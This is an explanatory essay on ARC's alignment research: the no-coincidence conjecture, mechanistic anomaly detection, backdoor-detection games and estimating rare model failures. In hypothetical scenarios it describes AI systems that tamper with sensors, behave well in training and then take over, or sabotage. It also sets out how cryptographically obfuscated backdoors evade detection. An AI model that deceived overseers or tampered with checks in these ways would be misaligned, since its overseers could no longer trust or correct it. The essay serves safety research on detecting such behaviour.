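When ARC discussed this example, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how primes are distributed. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude have since proved the hypothesis and a generalisation of it, so part of that assumption may no longer be needed.

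The principle isn't supposed to cover every oddity. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of happening. There are about a thousand of these, so we should expect around ten to happen for no reason.

Eric Neyman of ARC published a formal version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), although ARC had formulated it two years earlier. It concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that whenever the last $n$ bits of the input are all 0, the last $n$ bits of the output are not all 0. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there exists an algorithm $V$, running in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed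 power of the input's size), that takes a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$ and satisfies two conditions:

- For every $C$ with property $P$, there is some $\pi$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, for which $V(C, \pi) = 1$.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, there is no such $\pi$.

Property $P$ is the outrageous coincidence. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and a random circuit should send each to an output ending in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. If we treat these events as independent, the chance that none of them happens is

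$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$ this is about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and the reason is easy to see from the circuit. The conjecture is, in effect, that every circuit with the property has a reason for it that a short piece of advice can point out.

ARC's earlier versions used ordinary circuits. In the first, the coincidence was a circuit that always outputs 1. An algorithm can detect this without an explanation by trying a few random inputs, and many random circuits output a constant anyway. The next version concerned circuits from $2n$ bits to $n$ bits that never output all zeros. Sampling doesn't settle whether a circuit has this property, but random circuits of this kind still don't behave randomly enough, whereas random reversible circuits do. ARC had also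 tried counting triangles in a random graph. The no-coincidence principle is true there, but only because the setting is too simple to be interesting.

The 99% also matters, because if $V$ had to reject every circuit without property $P$, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This means, roughly, that if every "yes" answer to a problem has a short proof, every "no" answer does too. Most complexity theorists think it is false, and so does ARC. Under the weaker requirement, $V$ only has to recognise structure that could make $P$ true, not decide whether $P$ is true. For example, if a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest, it has property $P$ with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. $V$ can accept all such circuits because they are a tiny fraction of the total.

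Neyman admits in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The evidence for it is thin. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small reversible circuits by a method a commenter had suggested, it was immediately obvious why they satisfied property $P$. This is encouraging, but small circuits leave little room for hidden structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, which makes it a bolder claim than the 99% figure suggests.

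Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of late 2026. Neyman expects that if it is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that satisfy $P$ by luck. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

### A version for neural networks

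Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, tried to make the conjecture more relevant to neural networks. They first asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs. For very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, correlations between outputs vanish with depth exactly when the activation function $\sigma$, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages to zero over a standard normal input $z$.

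To see why, take two inputs whose correlation at some layer is $k$. At the next layer it is

$$\mathcal{C}(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard normal variables with correlation $k$. If $k = 0$, this equals $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2 / \mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$, which is zero only if $\sigma$ averages to zero. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, gives $1/\pi \approx 0.32$. Two unrelated inputs therefore become somewhat correlated after one layer, and in a deep network the correlation approaches 1. The function tanh averages to zero, so correlations shrink towards 0. Subtracting a constant from ReLU has the same effect.

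Dunbar and Aaronson then restate the conjecture for random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and depth proportional to $\log n$. Their rare property is that none of the $2^n$ inputs with entries $\pm 1$ produces an all-negative output. They take no position on whether this version is true.

As stated, though, the property doesn't seem to be rare. A single output is all negative with probability $2^{-n}$, and there are $2^n$ inputs. If the outputs are nearly independent, the chance that none is all negative is $(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^n} \approx 1/e$, or about 37%, so an algorithm can't accept all of those networks while rejecting 99% of random ones. ARC's version avoids this by having many more inputs than are needed to make a coincidence likely. The neural version could do the same by requiring, say, that no input makes the first half of the outputs all negative, which has a chance of about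 $e^{-2^{n/2}}$. Dunbar and Aaronson themselves point out another limitation. They show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, while for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small.

Even a corrected version would apply only to networks with random weights, and training adds further difficulties. ARC notes that some weights may have no explanation except that training adjusted them to match an average in the data. For example, the rules of chess determine how much a queen is worth compared with a pawn, but a network may simply have learned the ratio from many games. The inputs are also harder to describe than a circuit's, which are uniformly random bits. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that nobody can write down the distribution of messages that people send to ChatGPT. It is available only as a large collection of examples, and a deductive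 explanation of the model's behaviour has to start from those.

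## Detecting when a model's output arises for an unusual reason

ARC plans to use explanations to address ELK through mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which checks whether a model's output on a new input arises for the same reason as its outputs did in training. Christiano described this approach in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. MAD builds on ARC's 2021 idea of asking why a reporter's answers are consistent, and ARC had spent the previous year shifting almost all its work to it.

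### What goes in and what comes out

The method takes four inputs:

- A function $f$, made up of the model and some property of its output. In the vault, $f(x)$ could be 1 if the predictor forecasts that the diamond will look safe, and 0 otherwise.
- A set $D$ of trusted examples, in which the diamond looks safe only when it is safe.
- An explanation $\pi$ of how $f$ behaves on $D$.
- A new input $x^*$.

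On $D$, $f$ varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$. The method estimates how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that explain this variation. If they account for little of it, $f(x^*)$ arises for an unusual reason.

When the predictor forecasts a diamond, ARC wants an explanation in terms of the network's weights and inputs, rather than one that says training rewarded accurate forecasts and the diamond was there. This is because the weights determine what the network does, regardless of how training produced them.

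The method differs from ordinary outlier detection, which a factory might use to reject any widget whose measurements are far from the average. Mark Xu drew this comparison in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. If a network that has learned to add uses the same algorithm on numbers larger than any in its training data, that shouldn't count as an anomaly. An ordinary input should count as one if the network handles it in a strange way.

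Looking for outliers among the network's activations comes closer to detecting unusual reasons for an output. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman objects that a naive version treats every direction in activation space as equally important, though some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. ARC hopes to find the features that explain why the model does well on $D$, such as the product of three activations, and look for outliers among them. Training a classifier to recognise tampering isn't an option, because $D$ contains no examples of it. According to the informal notes *MAD Agenda*, nothing in such data trains a probe to stop firing when the same behaviour has a new cause.

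### Can a thief leave the normal reason intact?

A picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels. It stays the same from frame to frame, and different cameras show matching views. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation for these regularities might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

Now suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video. The predictor forecasts the same picture, but the explanation no longer applies, because the two frames show different atoms. They match because the thief studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light the same way. If the thief tampers with the camera instead, the explanation fails at a different step, because the camera no longer records light from the vault.

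An atom-for-atom replica is a harder case, because the arrangement is the same in both frames. ARC replies that a full explanation must also include why atoms normally stay in place: the forces between them resist small disturbances. The theft was an enormous disturbance that the thief engineered to leave everything as it was. Christiano thinks that if some action did preserve the whole normal reason, it would be plausible to define that action as not stealing the diamond.

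This last step makes the claim look true by definition. Christiano has answered that critics can still search for counterexamples, such as a model that pursues a complex plan to tamper with the sensors even though no heuristic argument distinguishes the plan from normal behaviour. Such a counterexample would defeat the method however we defined "stealing".

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* draws the nearest thing to a counterexample from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether $n$ is prime by picking a random $a < n$ and seeing whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Primes always pass and most other numbers usually fail, but a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. For both primes and Carmichael numbers, $p - 1$ divides $n - 1$ for every prime $p$ that divides $n$. This is trivial when $n$ is prime, because $p = n$.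 For $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$, it is a coincidence that 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

Suppose people notice that numbers often pass the Fermat test, introduce the concept "prime" to explain this, and ask an AI for a number that passes and has a property that is rare among primes. The search may return a Carmichael number, which passes the test but isn't prime. Sensor tampering could be similar. The predictor could make the same forecast for a different reason, and nothing in it would distinguish the two reasons. Christiano admits that this would be very weird, because the predictor in some sense wouldn't know whether it was forecasting a theft.

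There are fast ways to tell primes from Carmichael numbers. One method looks for square roots of 1. Modulo a prime, the only ones are $1$ and $-1$, but $67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, so 67 is another square root of 1 modulo 561, and 561 can't be prime. ARC knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could distinguish efficiently. However, mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had better ones, and an automated method might get no further than the Fermat test. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If there is no efficient way to recognise tampering, the training strategies in the 2021 report fail too, because there is no honest reporter for gradient descent to find.

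### Which parts of the explanation may be dropped

A real explanation will have many parts, and some may describe tampering, because even a carefully chosen $D$ might involve a small chance of it. ARC begins with a simplified case in which the diamond can look safe in $N$ separate ways, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. The owner doesn't know which of these are bad, but believes that together they make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. A set $S$ of reasons is "plausibly good" if

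$$\sum_{i \in S} p_i \ge (1 - \varepsilon) \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

For a new input, the method looks for the plausibly good set that explains the least. If some such set doesn't explain why the diamond looks safe, the owner rejects the plan. For example, suppose three reasons account for 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the cases, and $\varepsilon = 1\%$. Only the rarest reason can be left out, so the method flags an input when that is the only reason that applies.

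This rule can raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. If a billion harmless reasons are equally common and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, any one of them can be dropped, so each looks as suspicious as tampering. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would help. The rule also needs explanations that divide into parts like the terms of a sum. If the method could include or exclude individual cases freely, the result would be meaningless.

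New situations cause more trouble. If $D$ contains no robberies, the method may flag a clever new defence against a thief as well as tampering, because both are equally unfamiliar. A commenter on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* objected that in the important cases we typically want something done for an unusual reason, such as when we want a new treatment for cancer. Xu says the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but can be in the vault for any reason.

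ARC's proposed solution uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In Xu's example, each sensor indicates a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would indicate one at once 25% of the time, but this happens 50% of the time because the diamond affects both. Each sensor can also misfire, but simultaneous misfires are so rare that an explanation can leave them out and still account for 99.9% of the variation on $D$.

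The method now looks for a set of mechanisms that explains 99.9% of the behaviour on $D$ and explains each sensor's reading on the new input, but doesn't explain why both sensors indicate a diamond together. If it finds such a set, it flags the input. When the AI builds a wall to stop a thief, the explanation has to include the wall, because without it neither sensor would still detect a diamond. With the wall included, the diamond's presence explains both readings together. When the AI tampers with each sensor, the explanation can include both acts of tampering without explaining why they occur together.

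| Why the diamond looks safe | Simple rule | Rule with two sensors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tries to steal it | Accept | Accept |
| The AI stops a thief in a new way | May flag | Accept |
| Someone tampers with both sensors | Flag | Flag |

ARC hopes for these results but has no general algorithm that produces them. Xu illustrates the risk with five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. Three of them together build a wall, and the other two each make one sensor indicate a diamond. A search for the cheapest plan that makes both sensors indicate a diamond will return tampering, which costs two dollars rather than three, unless something rules it out.

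Filan pointed out that tampering can have a common cause too, because a capable AI whose goal is for both sensors to indicate a diamond will usually succeed. Xu replied that the explanation has to include how the AI interferes with each sensor, not just its goal, but agreed this was confusing. The proposal therefore depends on how finely explanations divide into parts, which nobody can settle without a definition of explanation.

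### An AI that waits

ARC also hoped that MAD would detect deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can behave badly later. ARC describes a predictor with a hidden goal of producing paperclips. On $D$ it forecasts accurately in order to survive, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the video. After deployment it gives false answers whenever they would help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network may be involved in both cases, but after deployment the answers vary for a different reason.

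Filan described a hypothetical AI that is trained only on the first 40 days and plans to take over on day 50. Xu answered that any explanation of the AI's good behaviour during training has to include the fact that its check for day 50 always comes out negative. On day 50 the check comes out positive, so the method flags the input even if nobody can tell what the AI is about to do. However, a harmless model trained before 2024 may also contain something that stayed constant until the model first encountered that year, so the method could raise a false alarm.

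False alarms are manageable if new inputs come from the same source as $D$. With a million trusted examples, a harmless mechanism that never appeared among them should turn up only about once in a million new inputs. People could investigate each alarm and add any harmless mechanism to the list of normal ones. If the alarm is real, they can shut the system down and retrain it on that input, if the shutdown wouldn't itself cause a disaster.

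### Safe distillation

It is often unclear what should count as an anomaly. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, describes a variant called safe distillation that removes this difficulty. Developers have a trusted model $T$, which reasons at great length, and train a faster model $U$ to do the same tasks. They worry that $U$ may give good answers only until it is deployed. An anomaly is then any input on which $U$ acts differently from how $T$ would have acted.

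The detector has to run in about the same time as $U$, so it can't run $T$ and compare. Detection might still be possible, because $U$ solved the tasks in training and the right answer may therefore be somewhere in its activations. ARC considered safe distillation an easier problem that it would have to solve before MAD.

Matolcsi couldn't see how $T$ would help a detector find that answer. In his example, $T$ plays chess by searching every possible continuation, which takes exponential time, while $U$ is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move. Explaining why, and noticing when $U$ plays badly on purpose, would apparently require matching parts of the network to parts of the search, and he couldn't imagine what such a match would look like. If he is right, the trusted model clarifies the question but doesn't make it much easier to answer.

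### Backdoors as a test problem

Researchers can't easily test MAD on a superhuman thief, so ARC suggested the simpler problem of detecting backdoors, in which a model has two clearly different mechanisms. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger and almost identically on everything else. The detector receives the model and one input, and has to decide whether that input activates the backdoor.

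Finding a backdoor without being shown a suspicious input can be much harder. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses earlier work by Shafi Goldwasser and others, who used digital signatures to plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model can reveal.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies detection as a game using a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that take $n$ bits and return 0 or 1.

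1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and a function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A referee draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall: $\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}(f^*(x) \ne f(x)) \le \varepsilon$.
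4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender must say which.

The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger must be random for the defender to have a chance. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick two functions that differ only at that point, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original. The attacker must also choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class equals 1 at a single point. An attacker who had already seen the trigger could choose the $f$ that equals 1 there, then move the 1 to a random point to get $f^*$. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, they would see a function that equals 1 at a random point, along with an unrelated input.

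### When the defender can win

With unlimited computation, the answer depends almost entirely on the VC dimension $d$ of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of 0s and 1s, and it also governs how many examples a learner needs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

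where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

To detect a backdoor, the defender draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the function it was given, and learns from them to predict what the output on the suspicious input should be. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual output, the defender reports a backdoor. A sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs has at least an 80% chance of avoiding every input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender wins about 98.5% of the time, according to the bound in the proof.

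The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. A defender limited to polynomial time can still use the same voting strategy to defend any class that can be learned efficiently. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, at least if programs can consult a shared random function. For example, a collection of random functions can't be learned efficiently, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose.

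Polynomial-size circuits, which can express roughly what neural networks can, are not efficiently defendable under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a function that looks random to anyone without its secret key. To make $f^*$, the attacker alters the key so that it works everywhere except at the trigger, hard-codes the opposite answer there, and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender can then do only negligibly better than random guessing. A defender with the original key could compute what the answer should have been.

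### Defending without learning

Decision trees, which read one input bit at a time until they reach an answer, allow a much faster defence when inputs are uniformly random. The defender runs the tree once on the given input and reports a backdoor if the path to the answer is unusually long.

Only one random input in $2^k$ follows a path that checks $k$ bits. If the trigger's path checks $a$ bits in $f$ and $b$ bits in $f^*$, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs, so $a + b$ must be large for the change to go unnoticed. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$, at least one of the paths checks 30 bits or more. In an original tree with 1,000 possible endings, a random input follows such a long path with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million, so a long path is strong evidence of a backdoor.

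Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses how the function computes its answer on the suspicious input and doesn't run the function on any others. It is the closest thing in the paper to MAD, but they had few other examples of mechanistic defences. For formulas built from AND and OR, one might check whether any gate receives a combination of inputs that would be rare on random data. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It has a backdoor at a single input, yet every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. Multiplying out the brackets gives an equivalent formula with a part that equals 1 on only one random input in $2^{n-1}$, and this part reveals the backdoor. A defence may therefore have to rewrite a computation to detect what is unusual about it, and nobody has a general method for that.

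The learning defence transfers poorly to deceptive alignment. It avoids the trigger because the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive AI would choose when to act by careful reasoning. Training a fresh model might also produce another deceptive one. ARC is more hopeful about watching the model during training, which might provide the kind of information that the secret key does in the game. Both conclusions rest on an analogy, and the theorems don't establish either for trained networks.

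### False alarms and other objections

Matolcsi published his objections in 2025, after leaving ARC. His main objection concerns false alarms on harmless novelty. Suppose a thief attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. He found it hard to believe that any boundary around normal cases could include this one while still excluding sensor tampering. His former colleagues agreed that some false alarms were likely but expected them only in outlandish cases, whereas he thought a slightly unfamiliar drill might be enough to cause one. He also doubted that the disagreement meant much, because nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

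Christiano had anticipated this problem in 2022. He argued that even a detector that permits only familiar mechanisms would allow some superhuman plans, because people needn't understand a plan as long as the diamond appears on camera in the normal way. For deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people look more closely. But he accepted that ELK requires a detector that works in new situations.

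By the time Matolcsi left, ARC had another idea for such situations, based on the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If we delete half of the AI's actions from an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with each other. Deleting half of a plan to fake the footage may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Matolcsi liked the idea but raised several problems. If a thief is tampering with the cameras while the AI defends them, deleting half of an honest defence also produces an incoherent picture, and ARC had no answer to this. The AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and deleting parts of that plan needn't leave the job half done.

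One could instead delete parts of the explanation of why the plan works, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". But an honest plan also works partly because gravity is constant, and Matolcsi did not know whether the forecast would become incoherent if that fact were deleted. This approach and the two-sensor rule both lack a principled way to decide which parts of an explanation can be removed.

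He was also unsure that MAD would catch a scheming AI. Such an AI always does whatever gains it the most power, so it may turn on people for the same reason it used to be helpful. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" would catch it but cause more false alarms. Xu's answer about day 50 works well for a fixed check that never changed in training. It is less convincing for an AI that reassesses its chances each time, especially if it has already got away with small acts of sabotage in the trusted examples.

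An ARC researcher replied that false alarms were among the biggest objections, though Christiano still thought they could be overcome. The researcher thought the best case for the work was that a formal account of explanations that applied to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the plans for MAD changed. In 2026, Christiano replied to a related worry about an AI that delegates its task to another AI. He agreed that ARC's methods couldn't guarantee every later system's alignment, and said they were meant for aligning systems in the current paradigm.

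Xu told Filan in 2023 that the most likely outcome was "we just get nothing". Three years later, ARC's Mike Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Winer couldn't begin to say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, although many colleagues remained optimistic. ARC now lists MAD as an optional part of its plan.

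Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, still expects explanations to help developers write loss functions that depend on why a result looks good. In *Returning to ARC*, he says ARC has spent little time on this lately because finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck.

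## Estimating a network's behaviour without sampling it

Without a definition of explanation, ARC couldn't test mechanistic anomaly detection or easily tell whether its research was making progress. Its researchers wanted to estimate mathematical quantities by reasoning about them, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that they had no benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. In 2025 they chose sampling as the benchmark. They now aim to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

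Experiments or proofs can show whether a method meets this target. The target also gives explanations a purpose. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, recalled that it was always confusing why an explanation had to meet ARC's earlier criteria, such as surprise accounting. Under the new target, an explanation is good if it lets an algorithm make accurate estimates.

### Failures too rare to sample

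The main application is low probability estimation (LPE), which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to turn up in random tests. Take a model $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs, and a detector $C$ that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The task is to estimate

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big].$$

A developer who can test a model only a billion times will probably never see a failure that happens once in 100 billion runs. The failure may still matter, because people may use the model far more often than the developer tested it, or because the inputs may change in a way that makes the failure common.

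Hilton's example is a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, and behaves perfectly if it isn't. To catch this by testing, developers need a document, such as a newspaper, that convinces the model it is 2032, but a capable model may notice errors such as the wrong president's name. With a good estimator, they could randomise the details they can't get right, so that some rare combination is convincing. Suppose three neurons each detect one correct detail, and the model misbehaves only when all three fire. An algorithm that finds this structure can estimate the probability that all three fire, even if nobody finds an input that makes them do so. Developers can then train the model to reduce that probability.

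In an example from ARC, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Seeing it happen would take about $10^{18}$ random inputs, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately. The combined estimate depends heavily on independence. If one hidden cause always produced all three conditions together, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher.

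In ARC's wider plan, developers search for a distribution $D$ that makes the detector fire as often as possible, while training $M$ to make it fire as rarely as possible. LPE would estimate how often the detector fires, but other problems would remain. A model smarter than the detector may produce catastrophes that the detector misses, which ARC hopes to address separately. Developers also have to think of a suitable $D$. A questioner at Hilton's talk said that nobody would have predicted that humans would like ice cream, and asked how anyone would find a distribution that contains an equally strange trigger. Hilton answered with the randomised newspapers. That approach works for details that developers know they can't fill in, but it is less convincing for a trigger that nobody has imagined.

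Another questioner expected real dangers to involve long interactions rather than a single bad input. Hilton agreed that an estimator would have to handle a model that reads its own earlier outputs and runs programs, and said this sounded "kind of scarily ambitious".

### Experiments on small transformers

ARC first tried low probability estimation (LPE) on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which used transformers with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was a particular token. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal strings, scraps of Python and jumbled Spanish, and chose each input token independently.

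To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method was limited to roughly $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ runs, in which ordinary sampling would almost never produce a given target token.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the target is more common and then corrects for the change. If an input that produces the target has probability $p(x)$ originally and $q(x)$ under the new distribution, each draw of it counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a hit, so an input made a thousand times more common counts as a thousandth. One version raises the probability of each token that seems to favour the target, treating positions separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing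 one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that jointly favour the target.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, $a$ and $b$, and assumes they are independent. It can therefore combine the $a$ from one run with the $b$ from any run, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion combinations. Sorting the values lets the algorithm count the successful combinations without checking each one.

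QLD helps most when both parts contribute equally to the rare output. In an idealised version of that case, it needs about $p^{-1/2}$ runs to detect an event of probability $p$, while sampling needs about $p^{-1}$. For $p = 10^{-8}$, that is about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million. If the output depends only on $a$, QLD has no advantage.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the loss $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The average losses were:

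| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents ordinary sampling, which provides almost no information here. Importance sampling did best, but even its lowest loss on the four-layer model was slightly higher than the loss for a tenfold overestimate. QLD's lead over the constant guess fell from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four. Using many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling, so its independence assumption was evidently wrong.

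Wu and Hilton still preferred to pursue methods like QLD. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$ for the probability of that hash. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them, so it offers little new.

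The ranking in the table depends partly on how Wu and Hilton handled estimates of zero, which have an infinite loss. They adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Without the fitted curve, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens.

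They also built a new estimator, which starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, replaces the rest with varied copies of the survivors, and repeats. If half survive each round, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this estimator beat every older method on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD beat it when underestimates counted for much more, because QLD tends to overestimate, so a safety auditor might reasonably choose QLD even though it is less accurate.

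The smallest true probabilities are uncertain, because an event with probability $10^{-9}$ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu improved the estimates, but their method still draws random samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, whereas ARC wanted to avoid sampling altogether.

### The matching sampling principle

Sampling methods were doing better on transformers, so ARC went back to simpler networks, where it could hope to find the best algorithms and prove things about them. This work is based on the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that reasons from the quantity's structure can do at least as well, if it is told what that structure is. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle (MSP).

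Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$. It has two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$, and for a given $c$ we want the average over $x$. Running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random values of $x$ gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The MSP says that for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and for every $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$ of length $O(|\theta|)$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

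- $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon)$ runs in time $O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$.
- Its error, averaged over random contexts, is no worse than that of sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

- It is mechanistic.

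For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its mean squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

If the network had only the input $x$, the explanation $\pi$ could state the average output, and the estimator could copy it. With a random context of 100 bits, there are $2^{100}$ averages, one for each context, which is far too many to list in $\pi$. The explanation therefore has to describe something about the network that helps estimate all of them.

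ARC supports the principle with the example of a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for its average output, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that a gap this large must have a cause. Perhaps parts of the circuit are correlated because they reuse the same inputs. Then $\pi$ can include this fact, and the estimator doesn't need to run the circuit. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then $\pi$ can specify those bits, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations.

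If there is time for only 512 of these combinations, the estimator does only slightly better than sampling. This is why ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling in general. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit, but this is a hope that doesn't follow from the principle.

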